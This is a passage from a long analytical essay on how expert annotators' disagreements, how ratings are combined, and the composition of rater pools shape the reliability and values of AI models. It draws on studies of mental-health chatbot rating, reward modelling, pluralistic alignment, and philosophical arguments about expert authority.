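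The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is the rating form. On the psychiatrists' scale for boundaries, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 meant a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. Many answers could fit neither description. If a chatbot recommends a doctor and diagnoses nothing, but doesn't mention that it is an AI, a rater who looks for the disclaimer will give it a 2 and one who looks for the referral may give it a 4. Experts A and C did disagree about what a chatbot owes its users, but the scale also didn't specify how that disagreement should affect the score, so they had to decide for themselves.

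VERA-MH's rubric settles the matter with a rule that failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI is "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians who share A's view and clinicians who share C's will tick the same box because both can see whether a reminder appeared, but their agreement doesn't show that either group accepts the rule.

### The choice moves to the rubric's authors

A detailed rubric moves a contested choice from the people who rate the answers to the people who write the criteria. VERA-MH, for instance, classifies failing to ask about suicidal thoughts when a user may be at risk as having high potential for harm. This rule accounted for 144 of the 270 ratings on the dimension concerned. A psychiatrist using the rubric would have to apply the rule even if they thought that a blunt question early in a conversation can drive some people away.

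There are good reasons to make the choice this way. VERA-MH drew on clinical guidelines and research, and invited public comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts. Its rules are public, whereas Expert C's standard became known only because somebody interviewed C. A written rule also applies to every conversation, so a chatbot's score doesn't depend on which clinician rated it.

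Even under consistent rules, two clinicians who disagree about a single item can give ratings at opposite extremes, because the most serious fault in a conversation determines its rating on a dimension. The three clinicians were unanimous on about 75% of the 450 judgements. Compared two at a time, they disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%. The most common disagreement, with 63 cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

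VERA-MH shows that clinicians can consistently rate chatbots' responses to suicidal users, which the psychiatrists' results might have led people to doubt. It doesn't refute the claim that calibration can't remove some disagreements between experts, because its clinicians were never asked whether they agreed with the rubric.

The evidence for that claim is also limited. Jafari and colleagues had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, and each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so they can't show how often the psychiatrists would have contradicted themselves. They also read Expert C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw the most danger, but on their scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the scales, C saw less harm in the answers than the other two psychiatrists did, but still found them inadequate.

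Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, though the article doesn't include the counts or how the researchers chose the answers.

A better test would be to give VERA-MH's form to clinicians with different outlooks and employers, then ask them separately whether they endorse its rules. If they agreed about what the chatbot did but not about the rules, both studies would be right.

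### Percentages, single raters and averages

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether its models' answers in mental health conversations were desirable. These are raw percentages, so the comparable figure for VERA-MH is the 83% of pairs that agreed, not the 0.77, which is corrected for chance.

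For example, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians called half the answers desirable, but only 0.19 if they called 80% desirable.

Another easy mistake is to compare the reliability of one rater with the reliability of an average of several. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a study of diabetes counselling. Six senior British clinicians and an assistant built on GPT-5.1 answered patients' questions about glucose monitor readings. Three of the clinicians rated each of the 288 answers without knowing who or what had written it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for overall quality was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three.

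The second number follows from the first. Suppose each rating is the answer's real quality plus an error, and errors are independent. If the total variance is 1, an ICC of 0.272 means that real differences between answers contribute 0.272 and errors contribute 0.728. Averaging three ratings leaves the real differences alone but divides the error variance by three, to 0.243. The real share is now 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.243), or about 0.53. For any number of raters $k$ and single-rater reliability $r$, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

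$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

By this formula, a developer would need 11 clinicians per answer to reach a reliability of 0.8. For clinical accuracy alone, where the single-rater ICC was 0.087, the developer would need 42.

The same formula allows a fair comparison between the other domains and one where experts seem to agree very well. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior specialists score reports that 16 language models and 60 practising physicians had written on 60 real outpatient cases. The reported ICCs were 0.748 to 0.940, but these are for the average of all five specialists' scores. The table converts them to ICCs for one rater and for three.

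| Ratings | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health answers, all factors (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Diabetes answers, overall quality (Guo and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Counselling sessions, four of five scales (Kiuchi and colleagues) | 0.20–0.26 | 0.43–0.51 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, all reports (Xie and colleagues) | 0.37–0.76 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, physicians' reports only (Xie and colleagues) | 0.26–0.64 | 0.52–0.84 |

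The specialists in Chinese medicine still agreed with each other more than the other groups did, especially on diagnosis, partly because some of the reports were very bad. One model gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, and experts could mark that down without sharing an outlook. Agreement fell when the comparison covered only physicians' reports, which were more alike in quality. Good agreement also doesn't show that the prescribed herbs work.

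The diabetes study shows even more clearly how similar answers lower measured agreement. Its clinicians rated the assistant's answers higher than one another's, with averages of 4.37 and 3.58, and much of their agreement seems to have come from that difference. On the clinicians' answers alone, the single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.045. The similarity of the answers also helps explain why the clinicians agreed least about clinical accuracy, which sounds like the most factual of the six qualities. Most answers were reasonably accurate, so there was little real difference to detect.

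The psychiatrists also gave most of the answers fairly high marks, which may partly explain their low ICCs. It wouldn't explain why C repeatedly gave a 2 where A gave a 4.

### What an average hides

The Spearman–Brown formula treats disagreement as error that cancels out when ratings are averaged. If three doctors estimate a child's temperature by touch, their average is probably better than any one guess. But if three psychiatrists rate an answer 1, 3 and 5 because they want different things from a chatbot, the average is 3, the same as if all three had found it mediocre, even though one thinks the answer is dangerous or useless and another thinks it is excellent.

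In one real case, Experts A and C gave an answer a 4 and a 2 for boundaries. The average is 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still a little too directive. But the answer the two psychiatrists rated may have had no disclaimer and not been directive at all, in which case the training data would describe it incorrectly.

Adding experts to a panel doesn't resolve their disagreement. If half of all psychiatrists think like A and half like C, a panel of 1,000 will produce a stable average of about 3. High reliability would mean only that another panel of 1,000 from the same population would give nearly the same scores. Studies therefore need to report the reliability of a single rater alongside that of the panel's average. Kiuchi and colleagues, for example, report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average on the four scales where single experts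 reached only 0.20 to 0.26. Those higher figures match what the formula gives for all 15 experts, although only eight to ten rated each session.

Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging experts' judgements could make a model's behaviour therapeutically incoherent. They didn't train a model, so this remains a prediction. An average can be a sensible compromise when a developer has to release one chatbot for everyone, but using it is a policy choice, and the developer should be able to defend it as one.

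### Adjudication and majority vote

The traditional remedy is adjudication, in which a senior person settles the dispute. This works well when one of the experts has made a mistake. If one clinician says a chatbot gave no crisis number and another points to the line where it did, the dispute is resolved.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. Psychiatrist A or C would have had to give up a defensible view of good care to settle the dispute over disclaimers, and a long discussion might have produced conformity instead of a better answer. They also object that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find. That objection is too broad, because an adjudicator can also openly choose a policy, as long as the choice isn't recorded as a medical finding.

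A majority vote takes less work. Bentley tested a language model as an automatic judge against the majority verdict of the three clinicians. The vote was two to one in 113 of the 450 judgements, and these counted as much as the 336 unanimous verdicts, so the model was marked wrong when it agreed with the dissenting clinician. The psychologist on the panel decided the single three-way split.

The psychologist dissented in only seven of the 113 split votes. If all three panel members had been equally likely to dissent, the number would have been about 38. Psychologists may have been better at the task, or the form may have suited their way of working. Either way, letting them overrule the majority would have changed only those seven verdicts.

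Developers can preserve more information by training on the share of votes instead of the winner. If two of three doctors prefer an answer, the preference formula used for reward models gives that answer a target lead of 0.69 points. If all three prefer it, the target has no limit, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The reward model then learns that some preferences are weaker than others, but not whether the dissenting doctor misread the answer, knew something her colleagues didn't, or had different priorities.

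### Estimating who is reliable

Snow and colleagues needed expert labels to give more weight to the votes of careful workers than to those of careless ones. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works without expert labels. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

For two possible verdicts, a simplified version works like this:

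1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often she matches it.
3. Work out the verdicts again, giving more accurate annotators more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate rate for each type of error, so it can recognise a doctor who rarely misses a danger but often raises false alarms. Like a majority vote, it works well when there is a true answer, most annotators are better than chance and their mistakes are independent.

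Majority voting can fail badly when experts share a mistake. Suppose five doctors judge whether 100 answers about fever are safe. On 80 of the answers, each doctor makes four mistakes, but no two doctors are wrong about the same answer, so the majority is always right. The other 20 answers repeat an outdated rule and are unsafe. Two of the doctors know the new guidance and call these answers unsafe, but the other three learned the old rule as students and call them safe, so the majority is wrong on all 20.

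| | Three doctors with the old rule | Two doctors with the new guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 76% | 96% |
| Agreement with the majority | 96% | 76% |
| Weight each, from agreement | 3.18 | 1.15 |
| Combined weight, from agreement | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Combined weight, from actual accuracy | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The weights use the same formula as Snow and colleagues' simplest weighted vote, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. An ordinary vote on the disputed answers was three to two, but weighting by agreement makes it 9.5 to 2.3. If the two verdicts seemed equally likely beforehand, the method now gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the unsafe answers are safe. It also rates the two doctors who were right as the worst on the panel, and repeating the steps doesn't help, because each round confirms the last.

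If the developer had measured accuracy against answers with known labels, including some on the new guidance, the same formula would have selected the minority's answer. The developer could also have asked the two doctors why they disagreed, and they could have pointed to the guidance.

Newer methods, such as *REALM* (2026), estimate annotators' reliability while the language model is being trained and weight their labels accordingly. A simple version treats each label as either a real judgement or a random guess. Suppose the model gives a doctor's choice between two answers a probability of only 10%. If the method estimates that she gives a real judgement 90% of the time and guesses otherwise, the probability of her label is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 14%. If it estimates that she gives a real judgement only 20% of the time, the probability is 42%. Her surprising label then has less effect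 on training, because a guess would explain it. This limits the harm from careless annotators, but if the model has already learned the outdated rule about fevers, it also reduces the influence of the doctors who could correct it.

Some annotators may try to distort the results, for example to promote a product or a political view. One defence is to use the median, or middle, rating. If four honest annotators rate an answer 2 and a dishonest one rates it 5, the mean rises to 2.6 but the median stays at 2. The median fails if most of the panel is colluding. It also filters out honest dissent along with sabotage, since the ratings look the same.

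Any of these methods would probably discount Expert C's ratings. Somebody who gives the same score to 92% of answers looks like an annotator pressing one button, and even the full Dawid–Skene method would extract little information from such a score. But C had a clear reason for scoring this way. A developer who removes outlying annotators without asking them to explain their ratings can't tell a careless annotator from the only person applying a demanding standard.

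### Keeping the disagreement

To keep experts' outlooks visible, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking them to declare their clinical approach before they start, then storing it with each rating. A developer could train a model to predict how experts from each approach would judge an answer, and choose the approach that fits the product. A crisis line, for instance, might give most weight to clinicians who put immediate safety first.

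Building a separate model for each school of thought only works if the schools exist and experts can say which one they belong to. Stanford HAI describes the three outlooks as the clinical frameworks in use today, but the study found each outlook in only one psychiatrist. All three psychiatrists listed a biopsychosocial orientation, which considers biological, psychological and social causes together, and all three practised cognitive behavioural therapy, so a questionnaire about their training might have put them in the same group. Before building separate models, a developer should check that experts who declare the same outlook agree with one another more than with everyone else. Otherwise it may be modelling individuals' habits.

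Separate models are also harder to use in a general chatbot, where it may be unclear whether a user is curious about ways of coping or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues suggest detecting this from the conversation and switching approach, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well. If the detection is wrong, a person in crisis could get an answer meant for someone who was just curious.

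They also suggest that the chatbot could behave more cautiously, or pass the conversation to a person, when experts differ widely about a type of answer. That makes sense for suicide and psychosis, where a wrong answer can be fatal. But caution can also do harm, and Jafari and colleagues point out that people with no other access to care may suffer most when a supportive conversation ends too early.

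There may also be too few people to take over. Bentley cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week mention a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. If one in ten of those cases led to a ten-minute review, the reviews would take 20,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 500 people.

Escalation is much more manageable before a chatbot is released. In VERA-MH's data, for example, a reviewer would have had 114 disputed judgements to examine. She could correct simple oversights, rewrite unclear items and add missing details about the user. If she examined only the disputes, she would miss any mistake that all three clinicians had made, so she should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts. Some disputes would remain even after everyone agreed on the facts and wording, such as whether a chatbot should interrupt a distressed person to remind them that it isn't human. She can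 decide such questions for the developer, but she should record her decision as a choice, with her reasons and the view she rejected.

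## How does the choice of experts change what a model values?

If competent doctors disagree about which of two answers is better, a developer can reverse which one its model learns to prefer by hiring a different mix of doctors, even if no doctor makes a mistake or changes her mind. A model's "values" here are the priorities that show in its answers, such as how readily it advises people to go to hospital, how blunt it is and what it treats as offensive.

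### How a different mix reverses the result

In the fever example, answer A lists the warning signs and answer B doesn't. Suppose hospital doctors, who see the children who got worse, prefer A 90% of the time. Family doctors, who see many worried parents and few very sick children, prefer A only 20% of the time. If hospital doctors make 80% of the comparisons, the share that favours A is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

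The preference formula used to train reward models turns this share into a gap between the two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.76}{1 - 0.76} = 1.15$$

The table repeats the calculation for two other pools. Its last two columns show how often the trained model would choose A over B if it started out equally likely to give either. These values depend on β, the number that sets how strictly the developer keeps the model close to its starting point.

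| Hospital doctors / family doctors | Comparisons that favour A | Score gap | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 76% | +1.15 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | +0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 20 / 80 | 34% | −0.66 | 34% | 0.1% |

The trained preference reverses once hospital doctors make fewer than 43% of the comparisons. With a low β, training also exaggerates any majority. An evenly mixed pool favours A by only 55 to 45, but the model trained on it gives A 88% of the time. The model trained on the first pool almost never gives B, although about a quarter of the comparisons favoured it.

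This may be one reason why training on human feedback seems to narrow the range of views that models express. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with public opinion surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites them for the finding that such training tends to make outputs more alike. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between groups, although people often call it democratic.

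*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three alternatives. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook someone selects, or give each answer about as often as the population would. On the fever question, the first model would explain that doctors differ about when to worry, and the second would let a clinic choose its own doctors' approach. The third would give answer A to some parents and answer B to others. Few parents would want chance to determine whether they hear about the warning signs, though this approach might suit a question of opinion.

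### Choices made before anyone compares answers

A pool of experts that looks balanced overall can still be lopsided on a particular kind of question. If a data vendor sends every urgent-sounding case to hospital doctors, those doctors may make 80% of the comparisons about fever even though they are only half of the pool.

Annotators who write their own questions also influence which subjects the model learns about. Alice Chiao draws hers from her career in emergency medicine, and a family doctor would write different ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied this among the general public. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to language models about subjects they chose. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones did, and people from every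 other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But only 11% of the associations the researchers tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, and every topic drew a mixture of people.

Screening can change the mix again. Suppose a vendor starts with equal numbers of hospital and family doctors and tests them against reference labels that hospital doctors wrote. If the test removes half of the family doctors, the share of comparisons that favour A rises from 55% to 67%, and the score gap from 0.20 to 0.69. The vendor would see only that the remaining doctors agreed more closely with the reference labels.

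### What different people reward

The PRISM participants rated answers from 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately didn't define a good answer for them, and different groups preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and the small open model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The choice of topic can't explain all the differences, because people also disagreed when they asked the same thing. In one case, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked near-identical questions about whether God exists.

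The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on style, though the style features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Longer answers, numbered lists and closing questions raised scores. Refusals lowered them, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though to a lesser extent. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues wanted chatbots to state explicitly that they were AI. A model trained on the crowdworkers' ratings might well learn to leave out both disclaimers about opinions and reminders to seek professional care, even though the two are different.

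Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Expert pools are often small, so when three psychiatrists judge a model, the result may depend as much on which three were chosen as on their being psychiatrists.

In the American data, models chosen by panels of 100 white participants tended to get higher ratings from the whole population than models chosen by representative panels, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared beside up to three others.

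A person's attitudes can affect her judgements more than the group she belongs to. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and then answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech does real harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Race made much less difference. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

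A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found associations in the same direction. These are correlations, and answering questions about racism just after rating racist posts may have affected some people's answers. Still, a vendor who balanced this pool by race alone would have missed most of the variation. A CV doesn't show a person's attitudes to hate speech or a doctor's view of how much worry a parent should have to put up with.

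Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic language. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. Someone using the program could not tell this from the score.

### Training on one group's feedback

Differences in ratings matter less if they disappear during training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same amount of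 data from each group.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper's summary gives these gaps as about 3 to 5 percentage points. They are small in absolute terms, but not always small compared with the overall effect of training. Training on all participants' emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, so the political gap was more than half the size of the total improvement. The gap between men and women was about a seventh of the overall reduction in toxicity.

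The experiment shows that feedback from different groups produced measurably different models, but not that feedback from white and liberal participants makes models behave better. Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than white participants had, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps higher ratings lead to smaller changes in a model during training. GPT-4o-mini, the language model that graded the results, may also apply a standard closer to that of the white participants. Ali and colleagues checked the grader against human experts and found 85% agreement, but that result depends on who the experts were. The researchers would have to show the new answers to each group to find out which models it would prefer.

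Technical choices often made more difference than the choice of group. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the gap between men and women. Some of it may come from having more ratings to train on, but averaging, which leaves one rating per answer just as majority voting does, still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039, probably in part because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, which left little data. A developer could therefore recruit a diverse pool and then lose much of the benefit when it combines the ratings.

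Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. Asking a few members is therefore a poor way to learn what the group thinks.

Recruiting by country has the same problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used the PRISM data to train reward models for particular countries. Its tests counted a preference as specific to a country if it conflicted with a global reward model. The paper warns that this measure is convenient but doesn't identify authentic cultural values. A preference could also conflict with the global model because of one person's unusual taste or a misclick. All the data was in English, including the data from Chile, Mexico and Israel.

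Fine-tuning a model for a national culture can make it less representative. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models matched the survey answers of demographic groups before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Even among groups within Germany, it improved the match in only 18 of 48. The Mexican results were similar.

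### What is different about experts

PRISM, Sap and colleagues, and Ali and colleagues all recruited members of the public, so their findings are about demographic groups and attitudes. They don't show what happens when a developer replaces lawyers with judges, or French doctors with American ones.

The closest evidence on professional groups comes from *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”* (Sen, Giesel and colleagues, 2015). In that study, 72 scholars and 39 Mechanical Turk workers made 7,921 judgements of how closely two concepts were related, on a scale from 0 to 4. Some pairs used everyday words, and others came from history, biology or psychology. Psychologists counted as specialists when judging a psychology pair such as "cognition" and "language", but as general scholars when judging a pair from biology.

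Sen and colleagues found that crowdworkers, general scholars and specialists produced different reference labels. People with deeper knowledge of a field seemed to see more connections between its concepts. Programs that did well against the crowdworkers' labels did significantly worse against the other groups' labels. Even after training on the specialists' labels, the programs had trouble matching them, particularly those of the psychologists. These results limit Snow and colleagues' earlier finding that cheap labels can replace expert ones. Sen and colleagues think crowdworkers are a reasonable substitute when nearly everyone shares the relevant knowledge, as with everyday words. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors and medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes, differed in how they related medical terms.

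A psychologist who sees a link between two concepts may simply know more about them, and her rating doesn't show what she values. Sen and colleagues' task was not labelling hate speech, although Díaz and Smith cite them as finding differences in how it was labelled, which would be evidence about values. Díaz and Smith's argument that experts bring the values of their professional communities to apparently objective work is better supported. How strongly those values affect a trained model is much less clear.

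Professional norms are one likely influence. Professionals learn what to do when they are unsure, when to refer someone to a colleague and how much to promise. Lawyers who have learned not to give firm advice before seeing the documents may reward an answer full of qualifications, while their clients would prefer to hear what usually happens. A model trained on the lawyers' judgements could then learn to treat hedging as a sign of competence. Norms also differ within a profession, as the psychiatrists' conflicting clinical outlooks showed.

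The country where experts trained also affects their judgements. A lawyer may mark an answer as wrong because it describes another country's law. In medicine the differences can be harder to notice, because two doctors may agree about what causes a fever but follow different guidelines on when a child needs to be seen. HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, but there were only about four per country on average, too few to separate a country's medical norms from individual doctors' habits.

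Most experts also share a social position. They have spent many years in education, and many earn more than the people who will use the model. A doctor may think "see your doctor tomorrow morning" is excellent advice without considering a parent who would lose a day's pay by going. Hiring doctors of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds might not correct this if nearly all of them can take a morning off.

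The choice of experts may also affect a model's language. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that annotators' ideas of natural English become rules about correct expression, and that users can't see who set them. According to figures they cite from other researchers, half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. If developers replace such workers with American professionals, the models' standard of good English may change along with their medical knowledge. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure this effect.

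### The experts who accept the work

Even a vendor that invites every doctor will hear only from those who want the job. Suppose a country has equal numbers of hospital and family doctors. Hospital doctors work shifts and have some weekdays free, so one in ten signs up. Family doctors have practices to run, so only one in fifty does. Hospital doctors then make up five-sixths of the pool. If everyone judges the same number of answers, 78% of the comparisons favour answer A, although doctors as a whole would favour it by only 55% to 45%. The score gap is 1.29 instead of 0.20. Checking credentials wouldn't reveal the imbalance, because all the doctors have valid licences.

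Attitudes to AI could have a similar effect. Doctors who think chatbots should mostly tell people to see a doctor may not want to spend their spare time improving chatbots, and those who do sign up may be more comfortable with a model that gives direct medical advice. Pay could have a different effect by attracting younger doctors, people between jobs and immigrants whose qualifications the local authorities don't recognise. Some of these people may know more than established doctors about patients who struggle to get care. The overall effect is hard to predict without measuring it.

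A developer could measure fairly cheaply how much self-selection skews its regular pool of doctors. It could draw a random sample of doctors from a licensing register, pay them well for one hour and have them compare a few dozen of the same answers as the regular pool. A large difference between the two groups' judgements would show that the regular pool doesn't represent the profession, although some self-selection would remain because some of the doctors invited would decline. This method could correct for self-selection within the profession, but not for priorities that most doctors share and most patients don't.

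### Values that come from elsewhere

Annotators are only one source of a model's values. Reward models start out as language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that they keep some of the starting model's priorities. In one test, reward models scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

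Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with training, but reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more. At ten dollars each, that many expert judgements would cost a million dollars. Reward models built on a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. These results show that two developers could buy the same doctors' judgements and end up with reward models that have different priorities. But they come from one-word answers, which are very different from medical advice, so they don't show how much the starting model affects an answer about fever.

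People who write answers may also have more influence than people who compare them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The models changed most in the first stage, when they learned to reproduce written answers, and they changed very early in that stage. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made it 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed its neutrality and made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

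Bhatia and colleagues think the first result reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers. If so, OpenAI's annotators and policies, through GPT-3.5, shaped some of the priorities of a model whose developer had never hired those annotators.

Later training on a standard set of preference comparisons usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too strong, since one training method made a model 27 points more likely to take a supportive position on climate change. But they argue convincingly that the effect was generally smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same position. When they built pairs with clearly opposed positions, preference training could change the models' values considerably.

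Changing the mix of hospital doctors and family doctors affects what a model values only if the developer shows them answers that differ in something they disagree about. If two answers about fever both list the warning signs, but one is better written, both groups will probably choose that one, and changing the mix will have little effect.

Earlier training may also make it harder for a model to learn from a new group of experts. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, as it processed answers that PRISM participants had preferred or rejected. The preferred and rejected answers were clearly separate in the version trained only to predict text, but much less so, if at all, in the fine-tuned version. If the same is true of larger models, a model may learn less from a second group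 of experts added late in training than from the first.

Detailed instructions can shrink the differences between pools. PRISM and the study by Sap and colleagues let people apply their own standards, so they are poor guides to what happens when a developer sets the standard. A short definition may not be enough, since Ali and colleagues defined each quality for their participants, who still disagreed about most of the answers. Specific rules seem to work better. Clinicians who used Spring Health's 30-item form agreed closely, though they also shared an employer.

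Suppose the developer's instructions say that every answer about a feverish toddler must list the warning signs. If both groups of doctors follow the rule and choose A 95% of the time, the score gap is 2.94 whatever the mix. Hiring more family doctors would change nothing unless the developer also asked them about the rule. Some developers go further and write general principles that another model applies in place of human annotators, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance can impose a narrow set of values.

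## When does expertise give someone the right to decide?

A developer's rule about feverish toddlers can end the dispute between hospital doctors and family doctors, but parents may still ask why they should accept it. The developer could answer that it consulted people who know about fevers. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), a defence of democracy against rule by the wise, the philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't put anyone in charge. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that people should have power because they have knowledge.

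Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others and that the quality of decisions matters. But he thinks power over people needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He adds that a group picked for its education may share a bias nobody has noticed, which could cancel out its advantage in knowledge.

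Medicine separates expertise from the right to decide. A surgeon may know far better than her patient what an operation would do for him, but a competent adult can refuse it. A psychiatrist can have power over a patient, for example to detain him in hospital, but that power comes from a law that also limits it. No such law gives authority to a doctor who compares AI models' answers for a data vendor, and the people her judgements will affect didn't choose her and don't know who she is.

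Estlund is writing about governments, which, unlike chatbots, can fine and imprison people. A user who dislikes a chatbot's advice can also often switch to another. His objection therefore has less force against a small company's homework assistant than against a model that hundreds of millions of people consult, or one that a benefits office uses on people who have no choice.

### Copying, informing and deciding

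Coyne similarly distinguishes annotators who inform a developer from those who decide for it, and adds the common case in which they do neither. In that case, called extension, annotators copy the developer's view because its staff can't judge every answer themselves. If the staff think an annotator got one wrong, they have no reason to let her judgement stand. Under evidence, her judgement is a reason for them to change their minds, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under authority, it is a reason for them to act on it even if they still think she is mistaken.

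On this account, expertise counts as evidence. Coyne doesn't think any single annotator has authority over a model, but he thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role of the annotators | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
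|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer fits company policy? | Reference labels from the developer, or inter-rater agreement | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence of a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-rater agreement | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks, since views really do differ | Keep the share of people who hold each view |
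| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Neither of these checks, since the group sets the standard | Whatever is fair, starting from majority rule |

Majority rule is easiest to defend when people who lose one vote have a good chance of winning others, and much harder to defend to a minority that loses every time.

A developer can't give people authority and also have them copy its views, because choosing and correcting them for agreement takes away their independence. Having people copy the developer's views also conflicts with using their judgements as evidence, unless the developer simply wants the truth. A company with no opinion on children's doses should look for pharmacists, not for people who think like its staff. The same judgements can both serve as evidence and carry authority. Coyne borrows Estlund's example of a jury, whose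 verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

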